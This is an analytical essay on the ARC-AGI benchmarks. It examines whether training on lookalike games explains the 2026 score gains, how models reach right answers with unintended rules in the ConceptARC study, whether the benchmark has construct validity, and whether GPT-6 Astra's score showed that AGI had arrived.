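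Astra used few moves, but it was expensive to run. The adapter run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. People had lost their cost advantage on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026, but on these games they were still cheaper than the leading commercial models.

The foundation reports that Astra carried notes from turn to turn, using a shorthand it invented for each game to record objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. In one game with extendable mechanisms in different colors, it planned a sequence as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colors and the other numbers are lengths. Elsewhere it listed each control's coordinates and effect. Other models had written similar notes, but the foundation found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

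Notes like these count against the idea that Astra was finding solutions by chance, because they name the parts of a particular game and list what to do with them in order. However, a model that had practiced on thousands of invented games might write the same kind of notes, since such practice would teach it a compact way to record an unfamiliar game.

### Could practice on lookalike games explain the rise?

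Training on lookalike games would not be hard for a developer. The foundation built its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more and released it to the public. At that speed, one copy could process 86 million moves a day. The games also signal when the player finishes a level, which gives reinforcement learning an automatic reward. Generating varied games is harder, but the *Continual-ARC* project showed that AI agents can do it.

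The companies have disclosed very little about whether they did this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic had not explained why Opus 5 scored four times the previous record. The article calls targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors, and says that independent tests suggest narrower gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't specify whether the training included practice games.

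Scores barely moved from March to June, then rose sharply over the summer, about when models trained after the release would have started to appear. That timing raises the suspicion that the newer models trained on similar games, but it isn't enough to show that they did. Models also made large gains in long software projects and mathematics in the same months, and a model that has become better at pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps should play these games better too.

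GPT-5.4, an older model, provides better evidence. It scored 0.2% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, so its developers had finished training it before most of the public games came out. With the harness from *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, it averaged 41.29% on the public games and completely solved eight of the 25. A model with little chance to practice could therefore work out the rules of many games if it could keep a record and test its ideas in code. The test is imperfect because the harness was made for the benchmark and three preview games had been public since 2025. Still, training on similar games probably doesn't account for all of the model's ability.

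Training on similar games could more easily explain the gains with the standard harness. Playing many such games teaches a model to look for a hidden goal, use tutorials to learn a mechanic, and write down useful facts. Those habits would help most where the software provides the least support. They would also be domain-specific overfitting, which a bare harness does not prevent.

The foundation could learn more by running models from early 2026 with retained reasoning on the semi-private games. If GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 scored 30% or 40% under those conditions, much of the apparent gain in ability would have already existed in March. If they stayed near zero, the newer models' training must have added something important, though it would be unclear whether that was practice on games or better general reasoning.

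### The offline competition

Anyone can inspect the software of the systems in the 2026 competition. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the fully private games, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

Faisal doesn't describe the final winning program, but ARC Prize described an earlier Tufa entry, The Duck, when it led the competition at the end of June. The Duck ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, and let it treat each game as a coding problem. The model could view the grid as an image or text, write and run Python, make a move and check the result. The software dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Tufa found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and using images.

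The second- and third-placed entries in June were simpler. Both showed Google's open model Gemma 4 31B pictures of the game, kept a running summary of what it had learned, and asked it for its next move. The third-placed developer had also built a system to propose several moves and choose among them, but the best run used none of it. The useful parts of the harnesses seem to have been the general ones, which let the model see the grid, remember what happened and run code. This weighs against the suspicion that competitors do well by building human problem-solving into the harness.

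Frieder's entry, which reached 75.56 on the competition's leaderboard, is more informative about practice. It did not train any weights on the test games and had no learned policy for exploring. Each agent tried short batches of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remained available when the model's working memory filled up. The system ran on one graphics card for nine hours. However, one of Frieder's selected entries switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning, and the published summary doesn't show how much they affected the score.

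All of these entries involve domain-specific preparation by the foundation's definition, since people built them to play ARC-AGI-3, so they are weak evidence about what an unprepared system can do. But they show that a system can score above 70% on hidden games without a giant commercial model or leaked games. It may still need practice on similar games, depending partly on what the makers of Qwen and other open models put into their training data. Anyone with the published code could investigate this by swapping in an open model from before the summer of 2025, when the first preview games appeared, though an older model would also be weaker in other ways.

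## Whether right answers rest on the intended rules

ARC-AGI's scoring checks a system's answer but not the rule behind it. A right answer can come from a rule the puzzle's author didn't intend.

Suppose each input grid in an invented puzzle contains three bars of different colors and heights, and the output keeps only one of them. The author's rule is to keep the tallest bar. By accident, the tallest bar in both demonstration pairs also stands farthest to the right:

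| Grid | Tallest bar | Rightmost bar | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Red | Red | Red |
| Second demonstration | Green | Green | Green |
| Test grid A | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Test grid B | Yellow | Gray | Yellow |

A solver who keeps the rightmost bar gets full credit on test grid A and none on test grid B. If the benchmark uses only grid A, this solver gets the same score as one who applies the intended rule.

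*ARCANA* (2026), which presents another set of abstract puzzles, describes how its designers address this problem by adding or changing examples until only one rule fits. Here they could add a pair in which the tallest bar stands on the left. However, designers can exclude only the rival rules they think of.

Real ARC-AGI puzzles have the same problem. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) examines one in which an arithmetic formula and the intended rule give identical results on all five demonstration pairs. The formula gets one cell wrong on the test grid, a mistake that checking against the pairs could not have revealed. In a puzzle from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), the rule could be that a box turns blue when certain lines pass through it, or when they merely touch it. The system in that paper used its two permitted answers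 to try both.

It is hard to tell how often this happens because benchmarks of this kind generally supply answer grids but no written rules, as *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out.

### The ConceptARC experiment

Beger and colleagues avoided this problem by using ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the same format whose designers supplied the intended rules. It has 480 test items, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

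The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as rows of digits or as images, and could run Python code in some conditions. o3 ran at low and medium reasoning effort, and the other two ran at roughly medium. The models had to state a rule in words along with the output grid, and got one answer per item instead of the usual two. The human results came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers and wrote down their rules.

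The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule captured the designers' concept. An unintended rule fit the demonstration pairs but relied on something else. A wrong rule didn't fit the pairs, though it could still happen to give the right grid for the test input. Four graders separately classified the same 192 rules, and any two agreed about 85% of the time. The groups are therefore fairly clear, but sorting rules into them takes some judgment.

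These are the results with digits, medium effort and Python. The last four columns divide up the right grids only:

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

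More than a quarter of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. For people, the share was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules the graders couldn't classify.

Counting rules instead of grids also puts o3 and Claude about level. o3's grid accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the percentages imply that each model found the intended rule on about 57% of all items. Roughly half of o3's lead came from making fewer mistakes when it had the intended rule, and the rest came from getting more grids right without it.

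### Shortcuts

Some unintended rules used the code numbers that stand for colors. In one puzzle, the input is a line of colored cells and the answer is the color in the middle. One person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude's rule was to find the colors that occurred least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest. This rule fit every demonstration pair and gave the right answer, but the numbering is arbitrary, and the rule could have failed with a different one.

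Other shortcuts didn't involve numbers. In one puzzle, the solver had to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, and Claude picked the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so extra test grids don't always expose a shortcut. Puzzles about stacked shapes produced the most shortcuts. When the grids were written as digits, 71% of the models' rules that fit the pairs in these puzzles were unintended.

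Unintended rules are less reliable than intended ones on a new grid. Based on the percentages above, o3's unintended rules gave the right test grid 55% of the time, compared with 96% for its intended rules. Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules incorrect, and nobody told the models what the designers intended.

### Right rules with wrong grids

Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When the models received images instead of digits, their accuracy collapsed, but they still found many of the intended rules. The figures below are for medium effort with Python, as shares of all 480 items:

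| Model | Right grids, digits | Intended rules, digits | Right grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, Gemini found the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or matched a color to the wrong number. The researchers found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right. It did better with Python, probably because it could use image-processing software.

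Models sometimes fail to apply an intended rule correctly even when they can read the grid. When grids were given as digits, 30% of Claude's wrong output grids came with an intended rule. Larger outputs give a model more chances to make a mistake. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 beat people 80% to 61%. On puzzles that required removing stray cells and copying everything else, people beat o3 89% to 47%, though the models also used many unintended rules on those puzzles.

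### How far to trust a stated rule

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model asked to explain an answer may make up a plausible story from the answer alone, and that reading more explanations can't show whether it did. In the ConceptARC experiment, the models gave the rule and the grid in the same reply, but only after they had done their reasoning.

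Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid that came with it in more than 90% of cases. The matches on wrong grids are more persuasive, because many rules can lead to the right grid but few lead to one particular wrong grid. A rule that leads to the model's exact mistake therefore probably influenced its answer, though the model could have made up the rule to fit the mistake.

Newer models don't necessarily explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help predict their behavior, but finds that more reasoning effort makes explanations only slightly more faithful for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no more faithful for GPT-5.2.

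People can also answer correctly without being able to state the rule. In an experiment from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict the output of an AI system that responded to peaks and troughs. Of the 23 people in one condition who predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, only 12 stated the rule correctly. A wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence that a solver, human or machine, lacks the rule.

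The comparison with people has two further weaknesses. People saw images, so they couldn't have used the color numbers, and nobody knows whether they would have if they had seen digits. The graders also couldn't classify 19% of the rules behind people's right grids. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human share would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the reported one.

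A single answer is also weak evidence of the kind of rule a model tends to use. When the researchers ran 48 of the items three times, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times on only about 55% of the items, though the overall percentages stayed stable.

The leading models now score far higher than these three. ARC Prize lists several at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so they could rarely have relied on shortcuts that often fail. If a new model's unintended rules failed as often as o3's did, it could be using them on at most about 3% of the puzzles, or about 8% if its second answer were a fresh chance to get the puzzle right. However, newer models may find unintended rules that fail less often. GPT-5.2 scored lower when symbols replaced the digits, which may mean it still used the numbers that stand for colors.

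### Three kinds of error in the games

A game makes it easier to see when a player has the wrong rule, because each level tests what the player learned from the one before. ARC Prize examined 160 runs of ARC-AGI-3's public games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Its coding agents found three common kinds of error, and a person checked the findings:

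- The models noticed what a move did but not what it was for. This was the most common error. In one game, Opus saw that one control turned a container and another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container to the right angle and then dip it to copy a target picture.
- The models mistook a new game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "The central object might be the ball."
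- The models won a level without learning how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Winning a game level with a false theory of how the game works is like producing the right grid with the wrong rule. Opus would have received full credit on a static puzzle with one test grid.

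Opus tended to stick to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right idea but not act on it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

These findings are less certain than the individual examples suggest. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode in which it was asked to describe its thinking, not from the official test. ARC Prize's accounts of Opus 4.7 also conflict. According to the analysis, the model understood the mirrored movement by its fourth step in the reflection game. A month later, ARC Prize wrote that the model had needed 136 moves to get through the same level by brute force and "never verbalized the rule". The two accounts may describe different runs, in which case whether the model seems to have understood the rule depends on which run is examined.

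OpenAI's objection to the standard harness suggests that the software may also have caused some of the errors, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will have trouble learning from a win.

Later models stopped making these errors at different times. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 worked out the mirror rule within five frames and finished the level in 24 moves. But ARC Prize found that it still drew the wrong lessons from winning. After clearing three levels of another game, it spent about 490 moves on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always grasped the core mechanics, according to ARC Prize's analysis, quoted in newsletter writer Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. It usually lost because it couldn't turn what it knew into a long enough plan.

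GPT-6 Astra seems to have overcome all three problems when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Its notes recorded how each game's parts worked together, which earlier models had failed to work out. ARC Prize doesn't say whether Astra still mistook games for familiar ones or misunderstood its wins, but it is very unlikely to have done either often, since it scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than people on nearly every level. This applies only to the strongest models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October and Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, so both could still be making all three errors.

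### Checking rules after heavy practice

Checking the rule a system states helps show whether it got the right answer by coincidence, but not whether it worked the rule out or already knew it. A model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles learns what kinds of rules their authors favor, so it should state the intended rule more often while having less to infer.

When a model states a rule can help show whether it worked the rule out during the game or recognized it. The Decoder describes tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It can't have learned them by experimenting, so it must have recognized the type of game or made a good guess. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern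 fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result might be an isolated case and that the familiar game may not have tested novelty. Two games are too few to show whether Ning or Kamradt is right.

Designers of static puzzles could write several test grids on which the intended rule and its likely alternatives give different answers, and give credit only to a system that solves them all. Test grid B in the puzzle with the bars is one such grid. This test wouldn't depend on the system's explanation, but a system that had practiced the intended rule would pass it as easily as one that had just worked it out.

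## Whether a high score predicts ability outside the puzzles

Some critics doubt that puzzles like those in ARC-AGI could ever measure general intelligence. They think a system could solve every puzzle on its first try, with no training on similar ones, and still show only that it is good at grid puzzles. People who worry about practice and repeated attempts usually assume that the test would measure general intelligence if nobody prepared for it.

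### Construct validity

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its designers claim. A mathematics exam written in difficult English partly measures reading, so a low mark may reflect poor English rather than poor mathematics. Researchers check validity by comparing test scores with other evidence. If a test measures fluid intelligence, people who do well on it should also do well on other tests of fluid intelligence and on unfamiliar problems outside the test.

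Chollet asked for this evidence in 2019. He wrote that an ideal benchmark should establish how success on it relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. He also admitted that ARC-AGI did not yet meet this standard, and listed its main weaknesses:

- Nobody had established its validity. He called for large studies of people and, once AI systems could solve the puzzles, for studies of how well their scores translated into usefulness.
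- Nobody had measured how much generalization the hidden puzzles required.
- There were only 1,000 puzzles, and some probably overlapped, which might allow shortcuts.
- The scoring was all or nothing, and the format was too closed. People often solve real problems by testing a hypothesis and revising it.
- The puzzles might not capture Core Knowledge accurately, because psychologists may not fully understand it.

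Later versions dealt with some of these weaknesses. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, let a player test hypotheses. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) still considered ARC's validity an open question. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, which introduces a logical proof test called ProofGrid, they say they know of no evidence that ARC scores correlate with fluid intelligence or with g, the general factor in mental tests.

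ARC puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test whose scores correlate fairly strongly with g, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that similar-looking tests can draw on different abilities. Raven's is multiple choice, while an ARC solver has to construct the answer, search through more possible rules and get used to an unfamiliar setting of colored cells. Arkoudas and Batzoglou expect ARC scores to correlate somewhat with g, but nobody has measured the correlation.

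The designers' tests on people provide little evidence about whether a high score predicts ability outside the puzzles. People's ARC-AGI-2 performance had no clear link to their backgrounds, which the designers took as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving. But scores on established intelligence tests tend to correlate with education and occupation, so the result could equally mean that ARC-AGI-2 measures something narrower.

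People who are good at pattern puzzles are usually good at other mental tasks too, but a machine can be good at one task and incapable of others. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. So even a strong correlation between ARC-AGI scores and other abilities in people wouldn't show that the scores predict those abilities in AI systems. Researchers have to check that by testing AI systems.

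### What the puzzles leave out

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also object that ARC-AGI excludes language. According to a leading theory of human intelligence, fluid reasoning consists of deduction, reasoning about quantities, and induction. Psychologists test deduction largely with words and often test induction with figures. ARC puzzles cover only induction. Psychologists make the same complaint about Raven's, and some advise against using it alone to estimate g.

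The puzzles also test only some kinds of abstraction, such as noticing symmetry or that one shape is bigger than another. Science and mathematics depend more on concepts that can't be seen. A photograph can't show that a man is an uncle or that a finch evolved by natural selection. ARC-AGI-2 requires a little more abstraction than Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge, since the rectangles in the puzzle about holes stand for something else, but everything the solver needs is still visible in the grid.

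These objections are strong against ARC Prize's description of its benchmark as one that "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency", because no test that leaves out verbal reasoning can measure general intelligence on its own. The objections matter less if people use ARC-AGI alongside other tests, since many of those already assess language models in words.

Another objection is that ARC-AGI partly tests visual perception. People group colored cells into objects without effort, while language models often misread a picture of a grid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite an error analysis by Wang and colleagues that traced about 80% of models' failures on ARC puzzles to perception. Wang and colleagues also had one model describe the picture in words and another work out the rule from the description. Using a better model for the description raised the score considerably, even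 when the reasoning model stayed the same.

A system that reasons well can still get a low score on ARC-AGI if it perceives the puzzles poorly. This weakens the old claim that models failed because they couldn't reason, but it has little bearing on a model that scores 98%, since poor perception can't explain a high score.

Many of the best systems turn a visual puzzle into a programming problem, and their models were trained on enormous amounts of Python code. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that this brings language in "through the back door". A high score may therefore partly measure programming ability, a useful skill but not what the designers set out to test.

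ProofGrid's results suggest that reasoning tests are often too narrow. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 American mathematics competition exam, slightly ahead of the larger o3. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%, so the exam scores did not predict which model would do better. ProofGrid also needs evidence of validity, since writing proofs in a stripped-down logical language is itself a specialized task.

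### The fall from one version to the next

One simple check is to compare a system's scores across the three versions of ARC-AGI. The designers meant all three to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, so a system that does well on one version should do fairly well on the next.

The survey by Vahdati and colleagues, which covers results up to February 2026, found that scores fell sharply between versions for every type of system. Its main figures are 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the first two scores, but the 13% came from a specialized program that won the 2025 preview competition. When the full ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, Opus 4.6 scored only about 0.5%, so a single model's score fell much further than the survey's figures suggest.

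| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 77% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |

Both models used the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. The human figures are only roughly comparable. The 77% comes from online workers in a New York University study that Vahdati and colleagues cite, the 66% from the foundation's supervised sessions, and the 48% from OpenAI's estimate. People's scores also fell as the tests got harder, but far less than Opus 4.6's did, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's drop.

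ARC-AGI-2 scores did not reliably predict even which model would do better on the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but about a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-3.

The designers can answer that the games require more than finding a rule. ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modeling, goal-setting and planning, and a static puzzle needs no exploration. The standard harness's poor memory also made the games harder. A model could therefore be good at finding rules and still fail the games. This is a fair defense of ARC-AGI-2 as a test of finding rules, but it implies that a model could score 85% on ARC-AGI-2 while lacking abilities that general intelligence requires.

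Vahdati and colleagues blamed the falls in scores on "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", meaning that systems are bad at combining rules they know. That diagnosis now looks too strong, because nine months after the survey, GPT-6.2 scored almost as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, and it scored far higher on the games than systems did when the games launched.

In the 2026 competition, scores fell less for systems that people had adapted to both tests. Frieder used the same open model on both, with a different procedure for each, and scored only about 12 points lower on the games. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen and Tufa Labs took the top two places on both tests, with Chen first on ARC-AGI-2 and Tufa Labs first on ARC-AGI-3. The developers' skill may explain part of why success on the puzzles carried over to the games.

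### Other benchmarks and real work

One way to test whether ARC-AGI scores predict AI systems' other abilities is to compare many models' ARC-AGI scores with their scores on other tests. It is better to use models that came out at about the same time, because a simple correlation across older and newer models would be misleading. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two AI benchmarks will tend to correlate, just as children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age.

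The results table in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough version of this comparison. The Artificial Analysis index combines many tests into one score, and Terminal-Bench gives a model long tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score here is the one ARC Prize measured with the standard harness, to match the other two.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Artificial Analysis index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
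|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 61.2 | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | 60.9 | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | 63.1 | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | Not given | 65.7 | 55.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Not given | 62.1 | 44.5% |

The two models with the highest ARC-AGI-2 scores have the lowest scores on the index. Five models from two companies are too small a sample to establish a negative relationship, especially when their ARC-AGI-2 scores differ by less than six points. But a buyer choosing among these models would learn almost nothing about their general performance from ARC-AGI-2.

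ARC-AGI-3 predicts other scores a little better. It ranks the three models it covers in the same order as Terminal-Bench does, with Astra first, then Opus 5, then Sol. OpenAI's table shows the same order on several other tests of long computer tasks, including OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench. But Sol beats Opus 5 on hard mathematics and science questions. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for instance, Sol scored 83.0% and Opus 5 scored 73.2%.

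One explanation is that ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can pursue a goal through many steps, which matters more for computer tasks than for mathematics problems. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from three models and from benchmarks that OpenAI chose. TNW reports that OpenAI also changed five of the published figures after launch. The standard harness may also have lowered Sol's score more than Opus 5's.

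A low ARC-AGI-3 score can also badly underestimate how well a system handles hard or new problems. Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark's puzzle games, which ordinary people can play, yet it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. OpenAI reports that Sol also beat a randomized daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game wasn't wholly unfamiliar, because Sol had probably read a lot about the first *Slay the Spire*.

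With the same harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but only 0.3 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general intelligence, such a large gain should have come with gains on most other tests.

The index figure hides large differences: Astra was much better than Sol at some kinds of work and no better, or worse, at others. TNW reports that Astra gained about 80 Elo points over Sol on long knowledge-work tasks, which means it would win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. It lost roughly as much on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, and also did worse on banking support and scientific Python. OpenAI's table shows a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day, so the index may have been part of the problem.

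According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team said that recent AI results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis draw on the same abilities as the games in ARC-AGI-3: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. That is plausible for long research projects. But Sol proved an open conjecture while failing most of the games, so either mathematical research doesn't need these abilities in the form the games test, or the games failed to detect them.

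### A measure or an indicator?

The designers at ARC Prize make a more modest claim, that the benchmark "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning models in 2024. Scores jumped with the o3 preview, and models of its kind did turn out to be a major advance. This claim doesn't depend on ARC-AGI predicting anything in detail.

ARC-AGI could be a good indicator that something important has changed without measuring intelligence. For it to measure intelligence, a system that scored 80% would need to be more intelligent than one that scored 40%, and the difference would have to show up outside the puzzles.

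A benchmark meant to signal AI progress can be judged by how often it misses real advances or signals ones that didn't happen, and ARC-AGI's record is short. It gave a clear signal in 2024, but OpenAI had already announced large gains in competition mathematics with its earlier reasoning model, o1, that September. ARC-AGI scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o, even though the models became far more useful. It is harder to say whether the jump on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026 was another good signal. Models made striking progress in mathematics and software at about the same time, but the testers also changed the software used in the tests.

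ARC-AGI is better as an indicator of general intelligence than as a measure of it. It was most informative when a new kind of system first did well on a format that earlier systems had failed. Once developers know the format and train for it, further gains are less informative. The difference between 95% and 98% on ARC-AGI-2 is probably almost no evidence of which of two models is more intelligent.

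### Did Astra's score show that AGI had arrived?

The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He presented this as a personal view, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*), and left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

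Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI. The launch post supports Horne's more cautious reading. In it, OpenAI calls Astra "a new generation of intelligence" and says that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, which is a claim about a benchmark.

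TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. That overstates the role of ARC-AGI, because OpenAI also cited Astra's results in mathematics, cybersecurity and office work. TechRepublic treated the score as support for Brockman and compared it with the average human tester's 48%. The comparison shows that Astra is better than most people at these games, but it can't show much about other skills.

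The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but did not draw the same conclusion as Brockman, noting that its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format". In its games, the same move always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. Real problems often have neither feature. The foundation had already said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

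The two organizations also mean different things by AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The foundation's definition requires a system to learn any skill as efficiently as a person. A system that needed enormous training to learn each common job could meet OpenAI's definition but not the foundation's.

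An ARC-AGI score can't establish whether a system is AGI under either definition. Few jobs involve puzzle games, so applying OpenAI's definition requires evidence about work. The launch table gives mixed evidence of this kind. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. The foundation's definition covers any skill a person can learn, and 55 hidden games test only a tiny sample of those skills. The foundation was right not to call Astra AGI on this evidence. But the evidence doesn't show that Brockman was wrong, because passing ARC-AGI doesn't rule out being AGI.

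### Chollet's criterion

In ARC Prize's 2024 post on o3, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation therefore keeps releasing new versions of the benchmark, each an attempt to show that such tasks still exist.

A reader commenting on Alberto's article about GPT-5.6 compares this approach to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which tests can refute a theory but never prove it. The comparison fits because one task that is easy for people and hard for AI would refute the claim that AGI has arrived. Nobody can prove that no such task exists, since someone might still think of one.

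The criterion could still be useful if people agreed on what counts as a serious search. Suppose independent designers propose 300 new tasks, looking for ones that at least 80% of untrained adults can solve but the best AI system fails most of the time. If none of the 300 qualifies, the true share of such tasks is probably below 1%, because at 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This would be strong evidence but not proof, and it would apply only to the kinds of tasks those designers would think of.

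The numbers in this example are invented, and the choice of threshold affects which tests count as easy. Under the 80% threshold, ARC-AGI-2 might not count as easy, since people solved only 66% of the test inputs they tried.

It is also unclear which tasks the criterion should include. Folding laundry, for example, is easy for people but hard for robots. If physical tasks count, the criterion may deny AGI to a system that can reason about anything but handles objects poorly. If they don't, someone has to decide which other tasks to exclude. A model might fail a puzzle that depends on fine differences in color because it can't see them well, which is the objection Arkoudas and Batzoglou make to ARC itself. A task should count against AGI only if the system fails for lack of intelligence, and deciding that requires some of the understanding of intelligence that the criterion was supposed to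 make unnecessary.

ARC-AGI-3 lasted only six months. If systems solve every new test that quickly because developers train them on similar tasks, designers will always be able to make another one. The criterion would then correctly show that these systems still need their developers' help to learn new kinds of task. The most informative score on a new version is therefore the first one, from models whose training ended before anyone outside the foundation had seen the format.

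In July 2026, Alberto set a simpler minimum for AGI. Models must saturate every version of ARC-AGI, and even that may not be enough. By November, GPT-6.2 had roughly met this minimum, at least with its adapter. Under Chollet's criterion, this result shows only that the designers need new tasks.

### ARC-AGI-4

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. In September, the foundation had said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses that improvement to improve itself further.

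These aims fit poorly with Chollet's criterion. Ordinary people can count holes and learn a simple game, but few regularly come up with important new ideas, and none can redesign their own brains. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that most people couldn't produce, a model's failure won't show that it lacks something ordinary people have. The designers could avoid this by requiring small inventions that people make routinely, such as an improvised tool or a new strategy for an unfamiliar game.

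Inventions will also be harder to score than grid puzzles, which have one right answer that a program can check cell by cell. An invention may be good in a way the test's designers didn't expect, and judging whether it is new requires knowing what the system has already seen. A model trained on millions of examples of inventive problem solving might repeat an idea from its training that looks original to the judges.
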